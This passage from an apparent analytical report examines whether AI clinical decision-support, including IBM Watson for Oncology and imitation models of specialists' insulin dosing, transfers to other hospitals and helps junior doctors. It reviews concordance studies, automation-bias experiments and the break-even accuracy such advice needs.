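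Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* describes a 2017 training session attended by reporters from the health news outlet STAT. Three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers were deciding which treatment Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist objected that they had little evidence for ranking the options, but the group ranked them anyway. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience. He wanted to share that experience with doctors who rarely see the less common cancers, which is very close to the proposal's aim.

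The following year, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that only one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, according to slides that Andrew Norden, then a deputy health chief at IBM, had presented to managers. The doctors used invented patients, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The developers had started with real patients' records in 2014. According to the hospital, IBM switched because old cases do not always reflect the newest standards of care, and because invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments.

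Watson is therefore an imperfect comparison, because it learned what a few doctors said they would do, while an imitation model learns from what doctors did. Some of the differences favour invented cases, which can be up to date and contain everything the doctor considered when answering. But with only one or two doctors per cancer, their personal biases hardly average out. A doctor answering questions about an invented patient also doesn't have to deal with a frightened family or an insurer that refuses to pay.

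A model trained on the hospital's records might not have made Watson's mistakes, but it would also have carried New York doctors' preferences abroad. It would probably have carried more of New York's circumstances than Watson did, because real prescriptions reflect what local patients can afford and what local insurers cover.

In the Australian study *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making*, researchers trained models on one cancer team's decisions for 1,065 breast cancer patients. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* compares the best model with published guidelines. On the broader of two ways of counting chemotherapy recommendations, the model correctly identified 93 per cent of the patients for whom the team advised chemotherapy and 89 per cent of those for whom it did not. The corresponding figures for an American guideline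 were 97 and 12 per cent, so the guideline would have recommended chemotherapy for most of the patients for whom the team did not. The team evidently departed from the guideline in a consistent way that a model could learn. The team may have had excellent reasons, but a model used at another hospital would repeat the pattern whether or not those reasons applied there.

### Watson abroad

More than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson by September 2017, and IBM put the number at 230 in July 2018. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on the products they bought. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 70 institutions in China had used Watson for over 10,000 patients.

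Some hospitals rejected Watson, including one in Denmark whose oncologists agreed with it in only about 33 per cent of cases. The head of their centre complained that the software put too much weight on American studies. In Taiwan, where doctors follow the same guidelines as American doctors, a hospital leader expected the advice to be useful but noted that local patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects.

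Norden's slides also described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's own specialists and customers had identified. In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the advice came from a test and never reached a real patient, and that the software was meant to supplement doctors' judgement. The slides did not mention any harm to patients. IBM said that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year.

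The bevacizumab advice did not come from a New York habit, since the warning applies in New York too. Watson may have had too few training cases with severe bleeding. An imitation model can fail in the same way on unusual patients, and doctors at its own hospital would be as much at risk of getting bad advice as doctors abroad.

### Why doctors disagreed with Watson

Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies, nearly all in Asia, that compared Watson's advice with doctors' decisions. They give the range of agreement as 23.2 per cent, for 95 South Koreans with breast cancer, to 95.83 per cent, for 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer. Both groups were small, and the review's data also include a lower figure, 11.9 per cent, for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer.

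Part of the spread comes from how researchers define agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found 81.5 per cent agreement when a doctor's choice could match any treatment Watson recommended or listed for consideration. When only the recommended treatments counted, agreement was 52.7 per cent, in a slightly larger set of studies. The stricter figure is more relevant to a junior doctor who sees a single recommendation.

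The table gives four examples that Wu and colleagues include, with further detail on lung cancer from Yao and colleagues.

| Patients | Agreement | Likely reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, South Korea | 23.2% | Watson lacked the results of a gene test, which brought its advice closer to the doctors' decisions when researchers added them |
| Breast cancer that had spread, China | 27.5% | China had not approved some of the drugs, and local doctors often combined chemotherapy drugs where Watson recommended one |
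| Bowel cancer that had spread, South Korea | 64.2%, later 20.3% | Insurance began to cover newer drugs, but Watson still favoured the older ones |
| Advanced lung cancer, China | 73.3% | Watson did not include two drugs that Chinese regulators had approved |

The lung cancer figure rises to 90.3 per cent if each of the two Chinese drugs counts as equivalent to a similar drug that Watson did include, so much of the apparent disagreement was about which version of a treatment to use. The bowel cancer result is more worrying. Agreement fell by about two thirds because local doctors could prescribe better-funded drugs and the software did not yet reflect this. A hospital that had tested Watson before the change would have had no reason to expect the drop.

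Cost and national guidelines mattered elsewhere too. Emani, Rui and colleagues report in *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* that Mexican doctors departed from Watson's advice because it was expensive and did not follow Mexican guidelines. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which concerns novice and expert oncologists using Watson, reports that disagreement was often due to regional guidelines in Thailand and mainly due to cost in China.

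These practical obstacles explain only some of the disagreement. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, doctors attributed 48 per cent of their disagreements with Watson to clinical judgement and only 11 per cent to treatments that were unavailable in China. Clinical judgement could mean skill or habit. For example, Chinese doctors mostly give people with stage III lung cancer chemotherapy first and radiotherapy afterwards, while Watson recommended giving them together. Yao and colleagues say this is because Chinese patients tolerate the combination less well. That could be a real difference between patients or a belief that doctors pass on to one another. A trial in China could show which it is, but the rate at which doctors agree with Watson cannot.

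### Who was right when they disagreed

Low concordance abroad might mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that both treatments were reasonable. AISACS's lower concordance at its second hospital could have the same explanations.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired 313 Watson recommendations with the treatments that patients had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The two matched in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's experienced oncologists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

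| Panel's judgement of pairs that differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and about equally good | 21 |
| Both acceptable, hospital's treatment preferred | 14 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's treatment preferred | 18 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel preferred the hospital's treatment in 61 of the 147 pairs and Watson's in 37, and favoured neither in the other 49. The local doctors' choice was therefore judged better in fewer than half of their disagreements with Watson. Still, replacing their choices with Watson's would have made care worse on balance, by the panel's standard.

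That standard was the hospital's usual practice, which gave its doctors an advantage. On the other hand, several of the study's authors worked for IBM, and the study included only cases in which Watson's recommendations were available in Thailand. Like the AISACS reviewers, the panel did not check the cases in which the software and the doctors agreed. Strikingly, the hospital's treatment failed to meet the hospital's own standard in 47 pairs. In one of those pairs, both Watson and the doctors chose an outdated treatment for rectal cancer.

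Disagreement can also be useful. Emani and colleagues describe an Indian cancer team that changed its decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information, most often because of evidence on newer treatments. A system that copied the team's own past decisions could not have provided that evidence. However, the study did not show that the patients did better after these changes.

In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. This difference does not prove that Watson's advice was better, because the two groups may have differed in how ill they were to begin with. Wu and colleagues raise this problem in a similar study of bowel cancer, in which patients with advanced disease were treated in line with Watson's advice less often and died sooner.

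### Clinics without a specialist

An AI that imperfectly copies specialists has the most to offer where patients would otherwise have no specialist. Emani and colleagues cite estimates that about 60 oncologists serve more than 300 million people in West Africa. A general doctor there might do much better with advice based on New York doctors' preferences than with no cancer training, even if some of the advice did not fit local conditions.

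UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital came close to testing this. It had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson nearly all the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad. Chen said patients were now benefiting from top-level expertise, but his company owned most of the hospital, and Scientific American gives no results for its patients. The doctors could have followed Watson because they trusted it or had nothing better, so their near-total acceptance does not show that the treatments suited their patients.

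Chen also said that Bumrungrad had adapted Watson by adding local treatments and the Japanese guidelines that its oncologists used for stomach cancer. Those oncologists saw little point in the software repeating what they had just taught it. Chen thought the adapted version was far more valuable in Mongolia. Doctors there were therefore following preferences from New York with adjustments from Bangkok, and a hospital without oncologists would have had difficulty noticing if either did not fit.

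If the insulin model were moved from its teaching hospital to a small district clinic, at least five things would have to match at the two sites for the specialists' doses to remain good advice.

- The patients should resemble those in the training records, or differ only in ways that the model's inputs include. For example, about 15 per cent of lung cancers in Europe and America carry a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with 26 per cent in the study by Yao and colleagues. A cancer model could allow for this if the clinic tested for the mutation. The insulin model could not allow for widespread malnutrition if nobody recorded it.
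- The clinic needs the same drugs, at a price its patients can pay. Doses for a modern long-acting insulin do not carry over directly to an older, cheaper kind. Cancer treatment is harder still, since Emani and colleagues cite figures showing that radiotherapy and chemotherapy are available in only about half of low- and middle-income countries.
- The clinic needs the tests that supply the model's inputs. If it can't measure kidney function, the model may have to guess whether a patient clears insulin slowly.
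- Someone has to follow the patient up. A specialist can choose a fairly high evening dose if a nurse will check the patient's glucose during the night.
- The patient must be able to reach a hospital if treatment goes wrong. Specialists can take more risks when an intensive care unit is in the same building.

Poor follow-up alone could change the right dose. In the example of the patient whose steroid dose doctors had halved, specialists usually chose 16 units of insulin, although low blood sugar overnight was more common after 16 units than after 12. A nurse at the teaching hospital would find and treat a low reading, but at a clinic without a night nurse the patient could be unconscious by morning. A specialist who moved to the clinic would probably order 12 units. The model would still recommend 16, because it learned the specialists' decisions but not the reasons that would lead them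 to change the dose there.

A junior doctor at a remote clinic often has to decide whether to treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. The specialists in the training records rarely faced that decision because their patients had already reached them, so the model may have no examples of the advice that the clinic's sickest patients need most. Developers could add a rule that junior doctors should refer any patient unlike those in the training data, but the rule would have to account for the distance to the hospital.

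*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a treatment policy that works at one hospital may fail at another that documents or staffs its care differently. For example, if nurses at the first hospital record glucose only when they are worried about a patient, a missing reading suggests that the patient seemed well. A missing reading at a clinic that has run out of test strips gives no information about the patient's condition.

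Some kinds of expert help should be easier to send abroad than others. The Radiation Planning Assistant, which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed for clinics short of radiotherapy staff, outlines organs on a patient's scan and drafts a radiation plan for local staff to review. A heart looks much the same on a scan from one country to another, and a local doctor can see whether the outline follows its edge. The decision whether to give radiotherapy at all depends much more on local circumstances, and a doctor can't check it just by looking at the scan.

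Most medical software for poorer countries has not reached routine care. In Nkhono and colleagues' review of models for hospitalised children, 81 per cent were still prototypes or in development. One of the few that dealt with treatment came from a children's hospital in Cambodia, where researchers used local records to predict which antibiotics would work against a child's infection. They did not need a famous hospital's prescriptions because laboratory tests can show directly whether a drug kills the local bacteria, and where such tests exist, they are a better guide than another country's experts.

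### Adapting a model with local data

Developers can adapt an existing model to a new hospital by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on local records. Because the model keeps much of what it learned elsewhere, it needs fewer local cases than a model trained from scratch.

A Canadian study of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, shows how well this can work. Doctors treat the disease with drugs, a stent or bypass surgery, and the choice varies widely between hospitals. Cardiovascular Business' *CMAJ*, a news report on earlier research in Ontario, describes threefold variation in the ratio of stent procedures to bypass operations. The doctor who examined the patient's arteries and the hospital that treated the patient both strongly predicted the choice.

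EMJ's *Reinforcement Learning Improves Coronary Artery Disease Decisions* summarises the newer study, by Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), which used records of more than 41,000 adults. The researchers estimated how well the usual treatment policy of doctors at one site would have worked for patients at another, and the results often differed from those at the doctors' own site. They then trained models by reinforcement learning and moved them between sites. Fine-tuning a model on 10 per cent of the new site's data brought its estimated results close to those of a model trained on all of that site's data.

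This is encouraging for small hospitals but is indirect evidence for the proposal. The models learned from patients' outcomes, so the 10 per cent figure may not hold for models that copy doctors. *Optimizing personalized treatment strategies for coronary artery disease using deep learning*, a Calgary thesis on this line of work, explains that the researchers tested their policies on past records from Alberta, not on patients under treatment. Moving a model between hospitals in one Canadian province is also a much smaller step than moving one from New York to Mongolia. Ten per cent of a large hospital's patients over a decade may be more than a small clinic sees in several years.

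For an imitation model, fine-tuning also brings back local habits. The model that learned from Waterbury's doctors gives tonsil removal a probability of 0.20. If a developer fine-tunes it on records from Stowe, and those records end up with twice the influence of Waterbury's, the new probability is roughly

(1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.70) / 3 = 0.53

Software that displays the most likely decision would now recommend the operation for every child. Its recommendations would match the decisions of Stowe's doctors in 70 per cent of cases, up from 30, and the developer might report a successful adaptation. But the formula would give the same answer if Stowe's children really did have worse throats, so local records can't be used to tell whether the doctors' different practice is justified.

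A clinic without specialists has a worse problem, because its records contain the decisions of the general doctors the model was supposed to help. Fine-tuning on those records would teach the model to prescribe as these doctors already do, and the more local data the developer used, the less specialist judgement the model would retain.

Even without a clinic's own treatment records, a developer can give the software a list of the drugs and tests the clinic has, which would at least stop it from recommending something unavailable. Choosing a good replacement is harder. Suppose specialists gave drug A to 70 per cent of similar patients, drug B to 20 per cent and drug C to 10 per cent. If the clinic has no drug A, removing A from the options makes B the most likely choice. But the specialists may have kept B for patients too frail for A, and they might have given C to everyone else if A had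 run out. Their records can't show this because the specialists always had A.

Specialists could answer such questions directly by reviewing a few hundred of the clinic's own cases, knowing which drugs it stocks and how far away the nearest intensive care unit is. The developer could then fine-tune the model on their answers. Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors trained Watson in a similar way, but this version would use real local patients and preferably more than one or two specialists. Another remedy, which Norden suggested to IBM, is to base the advice on standard guidelines, customise it for each location, and let Memorial Sloan Kettering mark which recommendations are its own approach. A junior doctor in Bangkok or Ulaanbaatar would then know which advice reflected the New York hospital's preferences.

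Language models make it easier to supply local information because a clinic can describe its circumstances in the instructions. Wu and colleagues report that including clinical guidelines in the instructions to ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, increased its agreement with a Spanish lung cancer team. The advice may not have been better, but doctors can read written guidelines and object to them, while a habit the model learns from ten thousand prescriptions is much harder to spot.

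The clinic would still need to find out how its own patients respond, which might take a few months for insulin but many years for cancer drugs.

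## Whether junior doctors decide better with the model's advice

A model that copies a specialist's judgement well helps patients only if junior doctors decide better when they can see its advice. Researchers have tested this mostly on written cases, and most participants were not junior doctors. The results range from a large gain to none, and much of this variation comes from how each experiment defined a good decision.

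### The insulin experiment

In the experiment closest to the proposal, He and colleagues gave eight clinicians the records of 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and asked them to choose insulin doses. Four had one to three years of experience. The researchers classed the other four as senior, though they had only four to seven years.

Each clinician judged the cases three times, with at least a week between rounds. They worked first from the records alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation listing the ten factors that had most influenced it.

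| | Records alone | With the model's dose | With the dose and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the specialist panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the dose alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. When clinicians also saw the explanation, they did significantly better than they had unaided, but not significantly better than with the dose alone. As the proposal predicts, the gain came from the juniors, while the more experienced group barely changed.

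The order of the rounds weakens the result. By the third round, clinicians were seeing each case for the third time and the model's dose for the second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The more experienced clinicians repeated the same cases without improving much, which is some evidence against a practice effect, but they may have had less room to improve. A group that judged the cases three times without advice would have shown how much practice contributed.

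Four junior doctors is also a very small sample. If one of them was careless in the first round and careful in the third, that alone could explain much of the group's gain, and adding more cases would not fix this.

The average gain, a quarter of a unit, is smaller than the smallest step on most insulin pens. It could still matter if the advice corrected a few badly wrong doses and left the rest unchanged. With the explanation, 85 per cent of doses moved in the panel's direction and came within 20 per cent of its dose, significantly more than without any advice.

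The panel's opinion is an especially weak measure here because the model also learned from specialists' doses. The 2025 insulin trial measured patients' glucose instead, but it did not compare junior doctors with and without advice.

The explanations also deserve some caution. The researchers' method estimates how much each item of a patient's data contributed to the recommended dose by repeatedly replacing some of the data and recording how the dose changes. Some early explanations were medically wrong. One treated a patient's rise in glucose after a cut in insulin as a reason to give less insulin. The researchers therefore added penalties for explanations that broke medical rules, and the share of items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 53 to 74 per cent.

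These penalties change the explanation but not the recommended dose. If the model recommends a bad dose for a bad reason, the method may still list reasons that look sound, which would make the mistake harder for a junior doctor to spot.

He and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their effects, checked that the resulting explanations were not plausible by accident, and did not warn the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, with the largest effect on juniors. But they measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so the result does not show whether juniors believed the faulty explanations or, reasonably, lost confidence in a sound dose because of them.

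### Oncologists, psychiatrists and hospital orders

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports a much larger gain. At a cancer centre in New Jersey, ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer and three who did chose treatments for breast cancer patients, first alone and then with advice from Watson for Oncology. The software also showed them how other doctors had treated similar patients and how many of those patients had survived.

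The non-specialists were experienced doctors, but like juniors, they had little practice with this disease. Without Watson's advice, they chose a treatment that it recommended or listed for consideration in 75.5 per cent of cases, and this rose to 95.3 per cent with the advice. They changed 39 per cent of their decisions, whereas the specialists changed about 6 per cent and agreed with Watson no more often than before.

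This result used Watson's own options as the standard, so persuasive software with bad advice would have scored just as well. The breast cancer specialists provide a partial check. They had agreed with Watson in 87.9 per cent of their judgements before seeing its advice, so moving towards Watson usually meant moving towards the specialists.

But the non-specialists ended up agreeing with Watson more often than the specialists did, so they probably followed its advice in some cases where a specialist would have rejected it. During pilot testing, the centre's oncologists had found Watson's options for older women more aggressive than they preferred. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM or for Cota, the company that supplied the data on similar patients.

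In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) found no overall gain. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong on purpose. For example, one recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

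Five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average when working alone and 0.356 with recommendations. They scored 0.384 when the recommendation was right, a rise that could easily be due to chance, and 0.299 when it was wrong, a drop that probably was not. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667.

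Explanations did not help when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, showing a short list of the features behind it lowered the score to 0.262. The insulin experiment carried a similar risk, since a plausible list of reasons could accompany a bad dose.

In the third experiment, on hospital orders, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave 34 licensed physicians five simulated emergency cases and decided at random when the physicians could use Stanford's order recommender (*Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*). Like *ClinicNet*, the recommender mostly imitates doctors' past orders.

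The recommender's lists contained 59 per cent of the relevant orders (recall), compared with 41 per cent for the results of the physicians' own searches. Of the orders listed, 25 per cent were relevant (precision) with the recommender and 17 per cent with the searches. These figures show that the lists were more convenient, but they don't show whether the decisions were better. Physicians placed 17.1 orders per case with the recommender and 15.8 without it, in about the same time. The additional orders may have been tests that a busy doctor would otherwise have forgotten, or unnecessary tests.

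| Who decided | What the researchers measured | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten oncologists outside their specialty | Choices that Watson listed as acceptable | 75.5% | 95.3% |
| Three breast cancer specialists | Choices that Watson listed as acceptable | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists | Experts' rating of the chosen antidepressant, from 0 to 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 |
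| 34 physicians | Orders placed per simulated case | 15.8 | 17.1 |

The oncology and antidepressant results conflict partly because the studies measured correctness differently. The oncology study treated Watson's advice as correct by definition. In the antidepressant study, an independent panel judged the drug choices, and a third of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The doctors also differed in how willing they were to follow advice. An oncologist who mainly treats leukaemia knows that a breast cancer program may choose a better treatment than they would. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment typically had ten years' experience of prescribing such drugs, and many ignored the software. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who were not familiar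 with it at all. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how far to trust any one of them, whereas a junior on a ward could learn this by using the same software every day.

Jacobs and colleagues recruited their participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may not have tried very hard. That would help explain why experienced psychiatrists scored so low even without advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good advice can fail to help than that it usually fails to help.

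### Following advice because a machine gave it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow advice because a machine gave it, even when other information contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. They usually measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

The review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

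| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even so, they missed more than half of the system's errors. The system was right on 70 per cent of the last 40 mammograms. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion.

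A study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found a similar trend with experience. Its index of automation bias, on which values above 1 mean that wrong advice misled people, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

The tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine, called "automation bias", may apply to advice from people too. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice harmed their diagnoses equally under either label. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it just as much.

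Each physician in that experiment received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, who have less training in reading X-rays, 42 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis both times and only 17 per cent rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis both times. A junior who follows software too readily might therefore also follow a mistaken consultant, and a fair comparison would count the harm from wrong advice by either.

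Training doctors about AI does not remove their tendency to trust it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

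Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the harm among those who read the bad advice may have been greater. Because both groups had access to suggestions, the trial does not show whether physicians would have done better without any.

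In *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), Yang, Zhang and Wang gave junior anaesthetists advice from a general language model and planted errors in 5 of 20 cases. The juniors noticed 34 per cent of the wrong doses, some of which confused micrograms with milligrams. They also noticed 28 per cent of the cases in which the advice ignored a reason not to use a treatment, such as a severely narrowed heart valve, and 12.5 per cent of the errors about how quickly a drug acts. The study reports detection rates of around 90 per cent for senior anaesthetists, but it also states that they answered without AI advice, so it is unclear how they came to judge the errors.

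Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested software with a real limitation rather than a planted error. The software advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital, based only on how severe the COVID-19 is. The 23 participants judged ten cases, two of which needed admission for a reason other than COVID-19. One patient's kidneys were failing after chemotherapy three days earlier, yet the software advised sending him home. Explanations of the software's advice made some participants more critical of it and others more reliant on it.

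An imitation model for insulin similarly lacks important information if nobody records that a patient has stopped eating. In most of these experiments, however, doctors worked from a written case that contained everything relevant. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a junior doctor at the bedside would notice an uneaten lunch and overrule the model's recommended dose.

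Doctors' feelings are a poor guide to when they should reject the model's advice. In the insulin experiment, showing the dose alone significantly raised confidence but not accuracy. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It also cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but not much on either.

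### How accurate the model has to be

Junior doctors can gain from imperfect advice if it corrects more of their mistakes than it causes. Suppose a junior working alone decides correctly for 60 of 100 patients, and a model gives the right advice for 75. Suppose the junior also accepts 80 per cent of the advice that would correct a mistake, and 60 per cent of the advice that would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

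Among the 75 patients for whom the model is right, the junior would have been wrong for 30 without advice, and the advice corrects 24 of these mistakes. Among the other 25, the junior would have been right for 15, and the advice leads the junior to change 9 of these decisions to wrong ones. With the advice, the junior makes 75 right decisions instead of 60.

The break-even point is the accuracy at which corrected mistakes equal new ones. If a is the junior's own accuracy, r the chance of accepting right advice that would correct a mistake, and w the chance of accepting wrong advice that would spoil a good decision, then

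break-even accuracy = (a · w) / (a · w + (1 − a) · r)

In the example, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.32), or about 53 per cent. The table keeps r at 80 per cent and varies the other two.

| Junior's own accuracy | Accepts 80% of wrong advice | Accepts 60% of wrong advice | Accepts 20% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 53% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 69% |

Junior doctors who can't tell good advice from bad need a model that is more accurate than they are, but those who reject most bad advice can benefit even from a model that is less accurate than they are. The table also shows why the same software may help a first-year doctor but harm a specialist who defers to it just as often.

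The formula assumes that the junior doctor does no worse on the cases the model gets wrong than on other cases. If both tend to make mistakes with the same patients, the junior has fewer correct decisions for bad advice to change and fewer errors for good advice to correct.

It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is unrealistic for insulin. If each new mistake does five times the harm that each corrected mistake would have done, the break-even point in the first example rises from 53 to 85 per cent. A hospital could tolerate a less accurate model if its mistakes left glucose slightly high rather than dangerously low.

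The antidepressant experiment allows a similar calculation from measured scores. Clinicians scored 0.357 alone, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones, so the share of recommendations that had to be right was

(0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299) = 0.68

The researchers had made two thirds of the recommendations right. That is almost exactly the share at which the benefit of right recommendations would cancel the harm of wrong ones, so the lack of an overall effect is unsurprising. This break-even estimate is rough because the benefit of right recommendations was small and uncertain. If that benefit was zero, even a nearly perfect model would not have helped these clinicians.

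An accurate model can help a great deal, even if doctors defer to it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear. After seeing the AI's suggestions, they corrected 384 of their mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When the AI's suggestion differed from their own diagnosis, junior residents switched to it 80 per cent of the time and professors 66 per cent. When clinicians changed a diagnosis to match the AI's, the new diagnosis was correct 96 per cent of the time.

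*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues, citing other research, that junior readers can benefit the most from good advice and be harmed the most by bad advice. A hospital therefore can't predict how the advice will affect its junior doctors from the average effect on all its doctors.

The model should also be judged by its accuracy when juniors use it, which may be lower than the developer's figure. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the necks of the same five patients and an AI assessed each operator's images. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. The share of correct biopsy recommendations was 69.8 per cent before the AI's advice and 69.2 per cent after it. Five patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the accuracy of treatment advice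 could also depend on the junior using the model, who might not order troponin for a patient with chest pain.

### Whether expert records are needed at all

Collecting and cleaning specialists' records takes a lot of work, which would be unnecessary if a general language model gave juniors equally good advice. The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who randomly assigned 32 junior anaesthetists at a Chinese hospital to answer 20 written cases alone or with DeepSeek-R1, a general model that anyone could use for free. Sixteen anaesthetists with more than 15 years of experience also answered the cases. Two other experts marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

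| Average score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with DeepSeek-R1 | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| Completeness | 53.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| Safety | 70.7 | 90.3 | 94.3 |

The improvement is much larger than any in the insulin or antidepressant experiments, and it came from a model with no special training on experts' records. The remaining gap in accuracy between the assisted juniors and the seniors was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point lead for the assisted juniors to a 15-point lead for the seniors, so the study doesn't establish that the assisted juniors were as accurate as the seniors.

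The marking raises a more serious doubt. Two of the five pharmacology cases contained a planted dosing error, and juniors missed these errors about two thirds of the time. Yet the assisted juniors averaged 91.5 out of 100 in pharmacology, their best subject. Even if they got full marks on the other three cases, they must have averaged at least about 79 on the two with wrong doses. Either the markers did not penalise dangerous doses heavily, so a well-organised answer could score highly even with a thousandfold overdose, or the juniors somehow avoided repeating errors they had not noticed.

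The comparison also favoured the AI in two ways. The juniors working alone had no outside help, although a real junior can look up a dose or phone a colleague. An expert panel also wrote the cases to match published guidelines, which general models reproduce well. The study shows that such a model can supply textbook knowledge that juniors lack or forget under exam conditions, but it doesn't test judgement gained from experience.

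DeepSeek-R1 closed 94 per cent of the gap between juniors and seniors in pharmacology but only 48 per cent in airway management, perhaps because airway management depends more on examining the patient and on manual practice. A model trained to imitate experienced doctors might do no better, because treatment records also leave out much of what an anaesthetist sees and feels.

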